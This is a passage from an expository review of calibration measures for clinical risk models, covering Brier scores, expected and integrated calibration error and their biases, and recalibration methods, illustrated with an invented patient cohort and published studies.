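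Wang and colleagues also reported calibration intercepts and slopes, which can differ between models with similar Brier scores. Two models had Brier scores of 0.252 and 0.255 at the other hospitals. The first had an intercept of 1.15 and a slope of 0.92, so its predicted risks were far too low but had about the right spread. The second had an intercept of 0.61 and a slope of 0.56, so its predicted risks were too low and also too extreme. Shifting all the predicted risks upward would correct most of the first model's calibration error but not the second's.

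### Giving both outcomes equal weight

When events are rare, the ordinary Brier score can be low even if the squared errors are large for patients who have the event, because those patients are few. Some researchers therefore use a class-balanced version, which averages the squared errors separately for patients with and without the event and then takes the mean of the two averages. For the invented patients, the average is 0.561 for those with the event and 0.026 for those without, and the balanced score is 0.294.

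The balanced score is attractive because its two averages don't depend on how common the event is, provided the distribution of predicted risks within each outcome group stays the same. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* proves that a measure built from the event rate and these two averages is unaffected by the event rate only if it uses the averages alone. But a predicted risk must depend on the event rate to be correct, and the balanced score in effect tests the model in an imaginary population where half the patients have the event.

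| Predictions for the invented patients | Events predicted | Brier score | Balanced Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 136 | 0.074 | 0.294 |
| Corrected risks | 90 | 0.071 | 0.337 |
| 50% for everyone | 500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Risks with the best balanced score | 413 | 0.187 | 0.197 |

Correcting the model makes its balanced score worse, and predicting 50% for everyone scores better than the model does before or after correction. Multiplying each group's true odds by 0.91/0.09, or about 10, gives the best balanced score. Patients with a 12% risk would then get a prediction of 58%.

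*Predicting Donor Kidney Discard Using Machine Learning* (Schliephacke, Schult and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in real data. Its models estimated the probability that surgeons would transplant at least one kidney from a deceased donor, which happened for 77% of 4,080 German donors. Platt scaling, which adjusts the level and spread of the predictions, raised the balanced score of all six models by 0.005 to 0.032. The ordinary Brier score fell for three models and changed by at most 0.001 for the others.

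Logistic regression was the only model that was well calibrated before any adjustment, with an intercept of −0.01 and a slope of 1.02. Yet its balanced score of 0.187 was the worst of the five main models. Schliephacke and colleagues recognized that the balanced score favors probabilities closer to 50%, and judged calibration by the intercept, slope and plots instead. There therefore seems little reason to report the balanced score.

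### Comparing models on the same patients

The ordinary Brier score is still worth reporting when researchers compare models on the same patients, because the uncertainty term is then identical for every model and much of the chance variation cancels out. The invented model's score of 0.0742 has a standard error of 0.0057, which is twice the gain from perfect calibration. The difference between the original and corrected predictions has a standard error of only 0.0012, so a comparison on the same 1,000 patients can detect much smaller differences between two models. A fair test of the corrections would require choosing them in advance, using other patients.

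Strict properness protects such a comparison against misleading improvements. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, which had underestimated risk, every strictly proper measure improved, including the Brier score. But at the 10% threshold for advanced surgery, most summary measures of classification, such as the percentage of women classified correctly, got worse, so a researcher who relied on them would have kept the predictions that were too low.

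A better Brier score doesn't show whether calibration or discrimination improved, so comparisons should also include the CORP terms or a reliability diagram. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado note that combining several models can improve the overall score while making calibration worse. A better score also doesn't guarantee better treatment decisions, because it averages over all decision thresholds, including ones no doctor would use. Van Calster and colleagues therefore consider the Brier score useful for comparing models on one dataset but leave it off their list of essential measures. Papers that report it should also give the null model's score, so readers can see how much of a low value is due to the event rate.

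## Expected calibration error and its medical counterparts

The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, so researchers often want a measure of calibration alone. Machine-learning papers usually report the expected calibration error (ECE). Its closest medical counterpart is the integrated calibration index (ICI). Both give the average distance between the predicted risks and the observed event rates.

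### The average gap

To calculate ECE, researchers put patients into bins by predicted risk, take the absolute gap between the event rate o and the average predicted risk p in each bin, and weight it by the bin's share of the patients:

ECE = sum over bins of (patients in bin / all patients) × |o − p|

With one bin for each of the five predicted risks, the 1,000 invented patients give

0.4 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.046

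The predicted risks are therefore off by 4.6 percentage points on average. This equals the difference between the mean predicted risk of 13.6% and the event rate of 9%, because the model overestimates risk in every group. ECE has no sign, so a reader who sees only 0.046 can't tell whether the predicted risks are too high or too low.

Austin and Steyerberg (2019), in *The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) and related metrics*, replaced the bins with a smooth calibration curve. They read the height of the curve, c, at each patient's predicted risk and averaged the gaps:

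ICI = average of |c − p| over all patients

ECE and ICI are equal if everyone in each bin has the same predicted risk and the smoothed calibration curve passes through each bin's event rate. ICI is therefore ECE with a smoother in place of bins. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, on deaths in Ontario, found smoothing too slow for its data, so it replaced ICI with a calculation from 100 bins that is the same as ECE.

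Other indices summarize the same gaps differently. The table gives their values for the invented patients, both with the original outcomes and with the outcomes that produced the bent calibration curve.

| Index | What it measures | Original outcomes | Bent curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE or ICI | Average gap | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| E50 | Median gap | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| E90 | Gap that 90% of patients do not exceed | 0.08 | 0.08 |
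| Maximum calibration error (bins) or Emax (smooth curve) | Largest gap | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Estimated calibration index (ECI) | Average squared gap × 100 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The bent curve had a perfect calibration intercept and slope, but all five indices show that it was miscalibrated. Which set of outcomes fits the predictions better depends on the index. The bent curve has the smaller average gap but the larger maximum gap.

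The ECI runs from 0 to 100, but even a low value can indicate poor calibration. *Sample size calculation to externally validate scoring systems* reports that models with an ECI of 1.67 have turned out to be poorly calibrated. Because the ECI averages squared differences between predicted and observed probabilities, a value of 1.67 corresponds to a typical gap of √0.0167 ≈ 0.13, or 13 percentage points.

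None of these indices measures how well a model distinguishes higher-risk from lower-risk patients. Predicting 9% for all 1,000 patients gives an ECE of 0, better than the original model's 0.046, whereas the Brier score correctly ranks the original model as better.

### When the average and the maximum disagree

Austin and Steyerberg compared the indices on models that predicted death within 30 days of a heart attack. They built the models on 9,298 patients and tested them on 6,932 treated a few years later. Two of the models were logistic regressions, one with flexible curves for the continuous predictors. The others were a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and boosted trees, which are built in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the ones before it.

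| Model | ICI | E50 | E90 | Emax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.238 |
| Logistic regression with curves | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.227 |
| Boosted trees | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.039 | 0.182 |
| Random forest | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.063 | 0.066 |

The random forest had by far the smallest maximum calibration gap (Emax) but the largest average gap (ICI), which was twice that of either logistic regression. The logistic regressions had their largest gaps at the highest predicted risks, where there were few patients.

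The ICI result is more trustworthy than the Emax result here. The 95% interval for the first logistic regression's Emax ran from 0.083 to 0.452, and switching from one standard loess program to another changed the estimate from 0.238 to 0.158, but changed the ICI only from 0.014 to 0.013. However, an average can hide a serious error in a small group. If only 4 of the 20 invented patients with a predicted risk of 70% had the event, their predicted risk would be 50 percentage points too high, but ECE would rise only from 0.046 to 0.054.

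Austin and Steyerberg recommend the indices mainly for comparing models and say that no single cutoff for ICI defines acceptable calibration. Austin and colleagues later extended ICI, E50 and E90 to outcomes with competing events, using the curves described earlier for that setting.

### Small samples make good models look bad

Suppose a model predicts a risk very close to 10% for each of 200 patients and is exactly right. Ten equal-count bins hold 20 patients each, so we expect 2 events in each bin. But a bin has exactly 2 events only 29% of the time. With 1 or 3 events its rate is 5 percentage points off, and with none it is 10 points off. Because ECE averages the absolute gaps, these errors don't cancel out. On average, this perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.051, about half the patients' actual risk.

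*Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* calls this folding bias, because taking absolute values folds the negative errors over onto the positive side. The bias is largest where the true error is small compared with the uncertainty. In one of its illustrations, a true error of 0.010 appears as 0.025 on average, while a true error of 0.045 appears as 0.047. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the average gap in a bin of n patients is about

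0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where 0.8 is √(2/π). This noise floor falls slowly. With ten bins and a risk of 10%, it is about 0.017 for 2,000 patients and 0.005 for 20,000. Using more bins raises it, because each bin then holds fewer patients.

For the 1,000 invented patients, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.017. The observed 0.046 is far too large to be due to chance. But even 0.017 is above 0.015, the limit on the average gap for moderate calibration in the simulation study described earlier. A researcher who applied that limit to the raw ECE would reject most perfectly calibrated models tested on these patients.

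With 100 patients instead of 1,000, ECE would barely differ between the two models, averaging 0.054 for a perfectly calibrated model and 0.063 for the invented one, which overestimates the number of events by half.

The bias also distorts comparisons between groups of patients. If a hospital tests a perfectly calibrated model on 2,000 patients from a majority group and 200 from a minority group, and both groups have a 10% risk, ECE with ten bins will be about three times as large for the minority group.

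Binning can also make ECE too low. In the earlier example, 8% of the patients with a predicted risk of 5% had the event, as did 6% of those with a predicted risk of 10%. If one bin covers both groups, the gaps of 3 and 4 points cancel when weighted by group size, so the bin adds 0 to ECE instead of 0.024. With unlimited data, this cancellation is the only error left, so binned ECE can be too low but not too high.

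### How image researchers measured the problem

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this bias in image classifiers from the mid-2010s. Researchers usually calculated ECE with 15 equal-width bins. The team fitted smooth curves to the spread of probabilities and to the calibration of ten classifiers on three image collections. They then simulated data from those curves, so that they knew the true calibration error and could compare it with each method's estimate. They measured error as the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight than ordinary ECE does.

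Equal-count bins gave more accurate estimates of the true calibration error than equal-width bins. The classifiers usually assigned high probabilities to their predicted classes, so with equal-width bins most images fell in the top bin, just as most low-risk patients fall in the bottom one.

The bias also affected the choice of recalibration method. For each of the ten classifiers, the team used ECE to choose among three methods. Using the standard version of ECE led to the right choice in 3 of 10 cases, and using the team's own estimator led to it in 7. The team counted a choice as right if the fitted curves supported it, since nobody knew the true error on the real images.

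Another simulation tested how often researchers would notice that a model was miscalibrated. Detecting an error of 2 percentage points required more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, the error had to exceed 10 points to be detected reliably. These numbers apply to probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and would differ for a clinical model whose predicted risks are mostly low.

### ICI has the same bias

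A smooth curve also strays from the diagonal by chance, so ICI is above 0 even for a perfectly calibrated model. Austin and Steyerberg's simulations, which introduced ICI, showed this effect. When they fitted the correct form of model, all four indices shrank toward 0 as the samples grew from 1,000 to 5,000 patients, and Emax shrank most. Part of the decline was a real improvement in calibration, because models built on larger samples have more accurate coefficients.

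Smoothing reduces the bias because a smooth curve is less able to follow chance variation than ten separate bins. A four-parameter spline fitted to the 200 patients with a 10% risk would give a perfect model an ICI of roughly 0.03, compared with an ECE of 0.05, but 0.03 is still larger than the ICI of any of the four heart attack models. The ICI also depends on the smoother. In Austin and Steyerberg's simulations of correct models, splines generally gave the highest values and one of the two loess programs the lowest, so comparing ICIs from papers that used different smoothers is risky.

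### Rare events

ECE measures absolute gaps between predicted and true risk, so it can't be large when all the risks are low. Suppose a model predicts a 2% risk for patients whose true risk is 4%. It predicts only half of the events that should occur, but the gap is just 0.02. Predicting 50% when the true risk is 52% produces the same gap, although few doctors would care about that error. A model that predicts zero risk for every patient, when 1% have the event, has an ECE of only 0.01.

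Chance variation makes such errors even harder to see. If 1,000 patients each have a true risk of 4%, a model that correctly predicts 4% has an average ECE of 0.015 with ten equal-count bins, while a model that predicts 2% for all of them has an average ECE of 0.022. For the second model, the ratio of observed to expected events would be about 2, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.5 to 2.7, which shows the error far more clearly.

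The boosted trees in the heart attack study show how an acceptable average can hide a large relative error. Among patients with a predicted risk of 5% or less, the trees had an ICI of 0.019, compared with 0.006 or 0.007 for the other three models. An average error of 1.9 percentage points is large when the predicted risk is at most 5%. Dividing patients into risk ranges helps reveal such errors, but each range has fewer patients and therefore a higher noise floor.

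### Confidence in the most likely answer

Machine-learning papers often calculate ECE from the probability of the class that the model considers most likely, called the top label, and compare that probability with how often the top label is correct. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* describes this as the most common form of calibration for models with several classes. For a disease that is either present or absent, top-label ECE can miss errors that matter to patients.

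Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for each of 100 patients and a 90% risk for each of another 100. In the first group 5 have the event, and in the second 85 do.

| Predicted risk | Event rate | Top label | Confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | No event | 90% | 95 of 100 |
| 90% | 85% | Event | 90% | 85 of 100 |

Both predicted risks, 10% and 90%, are 5 percentage points too high, so the ECE for the event probability is 0.05. But the top-label ECE is 0, because the model is 90% confident about all 200 patients and correct about 180 of them, which is 90%. Top-label ECE puts both risk groups in the same bin, where the error in one group cancels the error in the other.

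The example above shows that top-label calibration is not equivalent to the stricter forms when there are only two classes, although *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a guide to choosing performance measures for medical image analysis, states that it is. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) also found that the two versions of ECE gave different values and explained that they evaluate different two-class problems.

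Top-label ECE can also miss a wrong event rate, a common error when a hospital adopts a model from elsewhere. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) describes a system that computed its probabilities using the wrong class frequencies, so all of them were wrong. Where the error left the most likely class the same, the probabilities changed by 0.07 on average, which barely affected top-label ECE. Where the most likely class changed, the confidence changed by 0.25, but there were few such cases. The error was clear in the calibration parts of the Brier score and log loss.

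There is no good reason to use the top-label version of ECE for a clinical model with two outcomes. Doctors often act at risks far below 50%, so whether the predicted risk exceeds 50% seldom matters. Papers that report ECE should state which probability they used, because readers can't tell from the name alone.

### Repairing the estimate

Equal-count bins are the easiest fix. They mostly separate patients with risks of 5% and 10%, which keeps some errors from canceling, but they don't address chance variation. Roelofs and colleagues choose the number of bins from the data. Their method starts with two equal-count bins and adds more until the event rate falls from one bin to the next higher-risk bin, then uses the last number of bins before that happened. Like isotonic regression, this method assumes that the true event rate never falls as predicted risk rises.

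Debiasing estimates how much chance adds to the gap and subtracts it. This is simple for squared gaps, because in a bin with n patients and event rate o, chance adds about o(1 − o)/(n − 1). For the invented patients, subtracting it lowers the average squared gap from 0.0029 to 0.0023, so the typical gap falls from 5.4 to 4.8 percentage points. Roelofs and colleagues found that debiasing and their own method were both better than standard ECE, with debiasing better for perfectly calibrated models and their own method better for classifiers with realistic errors.

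Absolute gaps need a different correction. *Simple, general strategies* proposes methods that need only the height of the calibration curve and its standard error at each patient's predicted risk. The plug-in methods treat the observed gaps as the true ones, calculate how much bias taking absolute values would then produce, and subtract it. This removes too little bias when the model is perfectly calibrated, which is where the correction matters most, because the observed gaps are already too large and the calculated bias shrinks as the gaps grow.

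The inversion methods instead estimate the true gaps that would produce the observed ones on average. The global version shrinks the whole curve toward the diagonal by a single factor. In simulations, it removed the most bias, although it could slightly increase the typical error of the estimate when there was little bias to remove.

Global inversion changes the ECE for the five groups of invented patients by only about 0.0005, because most of the gaps are large compared with their standard errors. If the study had one tenth as many patients and the same event rates, the noise floor would be just above 0.046, and the corrected ECE would be 0. That would mean 100 patients are too few to distinguish the model's errors from chance, not that the model is well calibrated.

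Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid the upward bias by never measuring a gap on the patients who were used to estimate it. They divide the data into five parts, learn a calibration curve from four, and apply it to the fifth, in rotation. This is called cross-fitting. For two outcomes, the estimate is

average of s × (y − p)

Here y is the outcome, coded 0 or 1, and s is +1 if the curve learned from the other patients lies above the predicted risk and −1 if it lies below. If the curve lies below the predicted risk for all the invented patients, as it should, the estimate is (136 − 90)/1,000 = 0.046. If it wrongly lies above for the 20 patients at 70%, their contribution changes from 0.002 to −0.002 and the estimate falls to 0.042. Picking the wrong side can only lower the expected result. For a perfect model, the chosen side is unrelated to the new patients' outcomes, so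 the estimate averages 0 before the researchers replace negative values with 0.

Berta and colleagues tested 17 estimators on predictions from 176 two-class models. They simulated the outcomes so that each model's true calibration error was known. Most estimators that fitted and measured the curve on the same cases overestimated the average absolute gap in 69% to 98% of the simulated datasets. The cross-fitted estimators overestimated it in 13% to 34%. V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the true error.

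However, V-ECE and ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins did not differ significantly in accuracy, and the estimators with upward bias were better at ranking the eight models built for each dataset. The smallest test set had 915 cases, so we can infer little from the results about a hospital with 200 patients. Berta and colleagues also proved that no estimator can be unbiased, even in the simplest setting. Researchers therefore have to choose between overestimating and underestimating the error, and a low estimate could falsely reassure a hospital about a poorly calibrated model.

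V-ECE can also divide the error into overconfidence and underconfidence, but these terms need care in medicine. A model is underconfident when the outcome it rates as more likely occurs more often than it predicts. For a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, that outcome is no event, so a predicted risk that is too high counts as underconfidence. The invented model overestimates risk in every group, but its ECE of 0.046 would divide into 0.044 of underconfidence and 0.002 of overconfidence. The theory behind the method would also allow a division into overestimated and underestimated risk, which a doctor would find easier to use.

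For a small clinical study, the most useful fix is probably to report the noise floor next to the ICI or ECE. Researchers can estimate it by simulating outcomes from the model's own predicted risks, recalculating the index each time, and averaging the results. If a model has an ICI of 0.03 and a perfectly calibrated model would average 0.03 on the same patients, readers can see that the score is not evidence of miscalibration. This method requires no new estimator and works with any smoother.

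### Should anyone report calibration error on its own?

The 73 experts in the *Metrics Reloaded* consortium came from image analysis, machine learning, statistics and medicine, and settled their recommendations through repeated rounds of surveys. They planned to leave calibration out, but included it after researchers outside the group asked for it. Median agreement with the parts of the framework reached 93% in the final round, but calibration measures remained a major point of debate.

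Some members questioned whether stand-alone measures such as ECE had any value. They worried that people mistake a well-calibrated risk of 20% for the patient's own risk, given everything in the scan, when it is only the rate among all patients who get that prediction. They wanted to judge calibration only with proper scoring rules such as the Brier score, which compare each prediction with that patient's outcome and so reward a model for getting closer to individual risks.

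There were also reasons to keep the separate measures. Someone interpreting a model's output may need to know whether 80% of the cases with a score of 0.8 have the disease. A proper scoring rule doesn't show this, because a poor score may come from weak discrimination. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023), a companion paper, concludes that the Brier score is suitable only for relative assessments of calibration.

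The objection is a strong argument against using ECE to choose between models, since predicting 9% for everyone gets a perfect score. It is a weaker argument against measuring calibration separately. The Brier score of 0.0742 doesn't show that the invented model predicted 50% too many events, and it doesn't show how close any prediction is to a patient's own risk either. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* suggests, as a compromise, reporting how much of a proper score recalibration would remove. For the invented patients this is 4%, which avoids the arbitrary scale of ECE but makes a substantial overestimate look minor.

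Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend different measures for different purposes. Researchers comparing the overall performance of several models should use a proper scoring rule. To compare ways of recalibrating one fixed model, they can use either a proper scoring rule or a measure of calibration error, because discrimination hardly affects the comparison. To tell users how far to trust a model's probabilities, they should normally report an estimate of the calibration error together with the square root of the Brier score, which is a guaranteed upper limit on that error. Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend top-label ECE only in rare cases.

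The upper limit, the square root of the Brier score, is of little use when events are uncommon. For the invented patients it is 0.27, five times the typical gap of 0.054, because most of the Brier score comes from the variance of the outcomes. The recommended estimate of the calibration error, which uses kernel smoothing instead of bins, has also done poorly in later tests. Berta and colleagues tested it on models with three or more classes, and it was too high in 99% of the simulated datasets.

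## Recalibrating a model for local patients

A hospital can recalibrate a poorly calibrated model instead of discarding it, using outcomes from local patients to adjust the predicted risks. The adjustment can be a single shift for everyone or a flexible curve, and a hospital with enough data can refit the whole model. More flexible methods correct more kinds of error, but they need more patients because they also fit more of the chance variation in the local sample.

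### From one number to a new model

The simplest correction changes only the intercept:

logit(new risk) = a + logit(predicted risk)

The best value of a is the calibration intercept, which is −0.53 for the invented patients. Using it lowers the number of predicted events from 136 to 90.

Temperature scaling, which is popular for neural networks, also estimates one number, but it divides the logit instead of shifting it:

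logit(new risk) = logit(predicted risk) / T

Temperature scaling moves every risk toward 50% when the temperature T is above 1 and away from 50% when T is below 1. The formula has no intercept, so it can't lower all the risks together. Among the invented patients, lowering the 5% group to its event rate of 3% takes a temperature of about 0.85, while lowering the 70% group to 60% takes about 2.1. With the best single temperature, about 0.79, the model still predicts 102 events, and the 70% group's predicted risk rises to 74%.

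Logistic recalibration estimates both a shift and a change of spread:

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

Here b is the calibration slope. Platt scaling fits the same regression to a classifier's raw score, so the two methods are identical when that score is a logit. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) uses the two names interchangeably and fits the regression separately in each diagnosis group. This gives each group its own correction but requires enough patients in every group.

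Some software instead applies Platt scaling to the predicted risk itself, using a + b × (predicted risk) on the right-hand side. In this version, no values of a and b leave the predictions unchanged, so it distorts a model that was already well calibrated.

Beta calibration uses three numbers:

logit(new risk) = c + a × ln(p) − b × ln(1 − p)

where p is the predicted risk. If a equals b, this is logistic recalibration. If they differ, the correction can bend, with a acting mostly on low risks and b mostly on high ones. In the earlier example of a bent calibration curve, the intercept was 0 and the slope 1, so logistic recalibration would change nothing. Beta calibration would turn predicted risks of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70% into about 7%, 9%, 15%, 40% and 94%. The event rates were 7%, 10%, 12%, 45% and 90%, so the fit is much better, though not perfect.

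Isotonic regression replaces each prediction with the height of the curve in the CORP reliability diagram:

choose f to minimize the sum of (y − f(p))², where f never decreases

It can follow almost any rising shape, but the number of steps it estimates grows with the data.

The table applies each correction to the invented patients with their original outcomes.

| Correction | Numbers estimated | 5% group | 10% group | 20% group | 40% group | 70% group | Events predicted |
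|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 2.4% | 5.9% | 14.8% | 37.5% | 74.4% | 102 |
| Intercept only | 1 | 3.0% | 6.1% | 12.8% | 28.1% | 57.8% | 90 |
| Logistic recalibration | 2 | 2.8% | 6.0% | 12.8% | 28.9% | 59.7% | 90 |
| Beta calibration | 3 | 2.9% | 6.0% | 12.6% | 28.6% | 61.3% | 90 |
| Isotonic regression | 5 | 3.0% | 6.0% | 12.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 90 |
| Observed event rate | | 3% | 6% | 12% | 30% | 60% | 90 |

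Isotonic regression matches the event rates exactly, but only because its predictions are the rates observed in these same patients. In another 1,000 patients from the same population, the 70% group might have 10 or 14 events instead of 12. Shifting the intercept removes nearly all of the error by changing a single number.

Full refitting keeps the model's predictors but estimates all their coefficients again from local data:

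logit(new risk) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ

Only refitting can change how the model weighs one predictor against another. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) matches each kind of error to a remedy. Logistic recalibration corrects errors in the level or spread of the predicted risks, and a flexible curve corrects a bend in the relation between predicted and observed risk. Adjusting the predicted risks cannot remove grouping loss, so the remedy is to retrain the model or give it more information.

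*External validation and extension of a diagnostic model* (Edlinger, Wanitschek and colleagues, 2017) tested a coronary disease model on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The predicted risks were wrong in both level and spread, with a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. Van Calster and colleagues report that re-estimating the coefficients improved calibration. About 2,150 of the patients had the disease, far more than most hospitals could use for refitting.

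Researchers have to test an updated model on new patients, because in the patients used to fit the correction, fitting removes the calibration errors it targets.

### Rebalancing rare events

Some miscalibration is avoidable, such as that caused by balancing the training data. When few patients have the event, developers often change the data so that half of the patients in it do, hoping that the model will give more weight to the rare events. Random undersampling discards patients without the event, random oversampling duplicates patients with it, and SMOTE creates artificial patients with the event by interpolating between real ones.

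Rebalancing also teaches the model a false event rate. Going from 9% to 50% multiplies the odds of the event by

(0.50/0.50) / (0.09/0.91) ≈ 10.1

A patient with a true risk of 5% has odds of 0.053. Multiplying these by 10.1 gives odds of 0.53, or a predicted risk of 35%. A true risk of 20% becomes a predicted risk of 72%.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in real data. They retrained published and new models for ten clinical prediction tasks covering 605,842 patients, once on the original data and once on data rebalanced with each of the three methods, and tested them on patients with the original event rate. Rebalancing did not improve discrimination. The median change in AUROC was −0.002 with oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE. The Brier score worsened by a median of 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method.

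If rebalancing only multiplies the odds, the calibration intercept should fall by the logarithm of the multiplier. The table compares this prediction with the study's results for undersampling.

| Task and model | Event rate | Expected change in intercept | Intercept with original data | Intercept after undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 |
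| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 |

In all four cases, the actual change is within about 0.1 of the expected one. Shifting the intercept back would therefore correct most of the miscalibration, but it could not recover the information lost by discarding patients.

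Oversampling and SMOTE can cause problems that are harder to correct. For deaths in intensive care, the intercept after oversampling was only −0.91, but the slope fell from 0.87 to 0.66, probably because the boosted trees had overfitted the duplicated patients. In one model of undiagnosed diabetes, SMOTE lowered the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.73 and the slope from 0.98 to 0.17. Shifting the intercept cannot reverse either drop. Andersen and colleagues did not test recalibration, but they cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which standard recalibration did not fully correct the miscalibration.

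The study's model of cardiovascular death had an odd intercept of −3.30 even when trained on the original data, in which about 3% of patients died. Rebalancing to 50% would produce almost the same value, so the "original" model may already have contained some correction for rare events, and the comparison is not very informative. In one exception, undersampling raised the AUROC of a model of low blood sugar in intensive care from 0.88 to 0.91, but its Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118.

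The study tested only an even split, so milder rebalancing might do less harm. But doctors can detect more of the patients who will have the event, which is the usual aim of rebalancing, by acting at a lower predicted risk and leaving the probabilities intact.

### Adjusting for a different event rate

A hospital's event rate may differ from the one in the development data for real reasons. The same odds calculation can then correct the predictions without any individual outcomes, provided somebody knows both rates:

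new odds = predicted odds × (local odds of the event / development odds of the event)

By Bayes' rule, the predicted odds equal the overall odds of the event multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much the patient's own findings raise or lower the odds. Suppose a model developed at a 30% event rate predicts a risk of 20%. The predicted odds are 0.25 and the overall odds are 0.43, so the likelihood ratio is 0.58. In a hospital with a 10% event rate, the overall odds are 0.11. Multiplying by 0.58 gives odds of 0.065, or a risk of about 6%.

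The invented model overestimates risk in this way. The formula would give the model's intercept of −0.53 if its developers had worked in a hospital with a 14.4% event rate.

The adjustment assumes that patients with the event have the same distribution of findings in both places, and that patients without it do too. This is plausible if the disease causes the findings, as when a tumor changes a scan. It is less plausible if the predictors cause the event. Suppose a model gives correct risks where the event rate is 9%, and a new hospital has a 15% rate only because it treats more smokers. If the model includes smoking, it already gives those patients higher risks, so adjusting for the event rate would count smoking twice and turn a correct risk of 20% into 31%.

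The adjustment would have made the predictions for the Innsbruck patients worse. The disease was present in 31% of the development patients and 44% of the Innsbruck patients, so the formula would have multiplied every patient's predicted odds by 1.75. But the predicted risks were already too high on average. The Innsbruck patients evidently had characteristics that the model associated too strongly with high risk.

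*ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) tested the adjustment on models that predict antibiotic resistance before the laboratory results arrive. The data covered 7.5 million culture-antibiotic pairs from four American academic medical centers. The method suits this problem because resistance rates differ between hospitals, and most hospitals already publish their rates for each antibiotic.

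The team trained models on three centers, recalibrated them with isotonic regression on other patients from those centers, and applied them to the fourth. This gave 20 combinations of a model and a new center. In five of them, the new center's resistance rate differed from the training rate by at least 3 percentage points. The adjustment lowered the ECE in four of those five, and the average across the five fell from 0.061 to 0.037. It lowered the ECE in 15 of the 20 combinations overall, and the average across all 20 fell from 0.044 to 0.033.

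The team also resampled the test data to create larger differences in resistance rate. At a rate of 40%, the adjustment cut the median ECE from 0.20 to 0.06. The resampling kept the distribution of predictions the same among resistant and among susceptible cultures, so it satisfied the method's assumption by design. The comparison between real centers is more informative, and there the adjustment left more than half of the error.

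Even that comparison was somewhat favorable, because the team used the new center's actual resistance rate in the test data, whereas a hospital would have to rely on last year's figures. In the same study, recalibration appeared to reduce the median ECE from 0.32 to 0.014 for 24 models trained at Stanford alone. However, the reported error is too low, as Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose between isotonic regression, beta calibration and no correction by comparing each option's error on the test data.

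Medical image researchers can combine the adjustment with recalibration. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, fit the correction to existing development images but weight each image by

weight = share of its class in the new clinic / share of its class in the calibration data

If 30% of the calibration patients have the disease and 10% of the clinic's patients do, each diseased patient gets a weight of 0.33 and each healthy patient 1.29. The team then fits a temperature plus an intercept for each class. With two classes, this combines logistic recalibration and an event-rate adjustment in one step.

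They trained neural networks for 30 medical image tasks and varied the class frequencies in the test images until the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest. After temperature scaling, calibration error still grew with the imbalance, as expected for a method without an intercept. The weighted method kept the error close to zero, even when the estimates of the new frequencies were slightly wrong. These test sets were also resampled, so the result shows that the method works when its assumption holds, but not how often it holds in hospitals.

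### What the large benchmarks favor

Two large comparisons from 2026 tested recalibration methods on general machine-learning data. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) ran nearly 2,000 experiments, 1,159 of them with two classes. Each experiment took one model's predictions on one dataset, fitted every recalibration method on a validation set, and measured the change in the Brier score on a test set.

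The team scored each method by its win rate, the share of competing methods that it beat. Three methods led the two-class experiments: logistic recalibration, beta calibration and quadratic scaling, which adds a squared term to logistic recalibration. A smooth spline came fourth. Methods that sort predictions into bins did poorly and often made the original predictions worse. Ordinary isotonic regression, which produces a step function, did worse than a version that joins the steps with straight lines. Platt scaling applied directly to probabilities was one of the methods that worsened the predictions of the older models for tabular data.

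The benefit of recalibration depended on the model. For those older models, the best methods had a win rate of about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for leaving the predictions unchanged. For image models, leaving them unchanged had a win rate below 0.2, so recalibration nearly always helped, though that result comes from only 13 experiments. Win rates also don't measure how much better one method is than another.

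Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, compared five recalibration methods on 21 types of classifier, using both log loss and the Brier score. One method, Venn–Abers calibration, runs isotonic regression twice for each new case, once as if the event had occurred and once as if it had not, and combines the two results.

| Method | Average change in log loss | Share of cases with better log loss |
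|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.2% | 63% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 50% |

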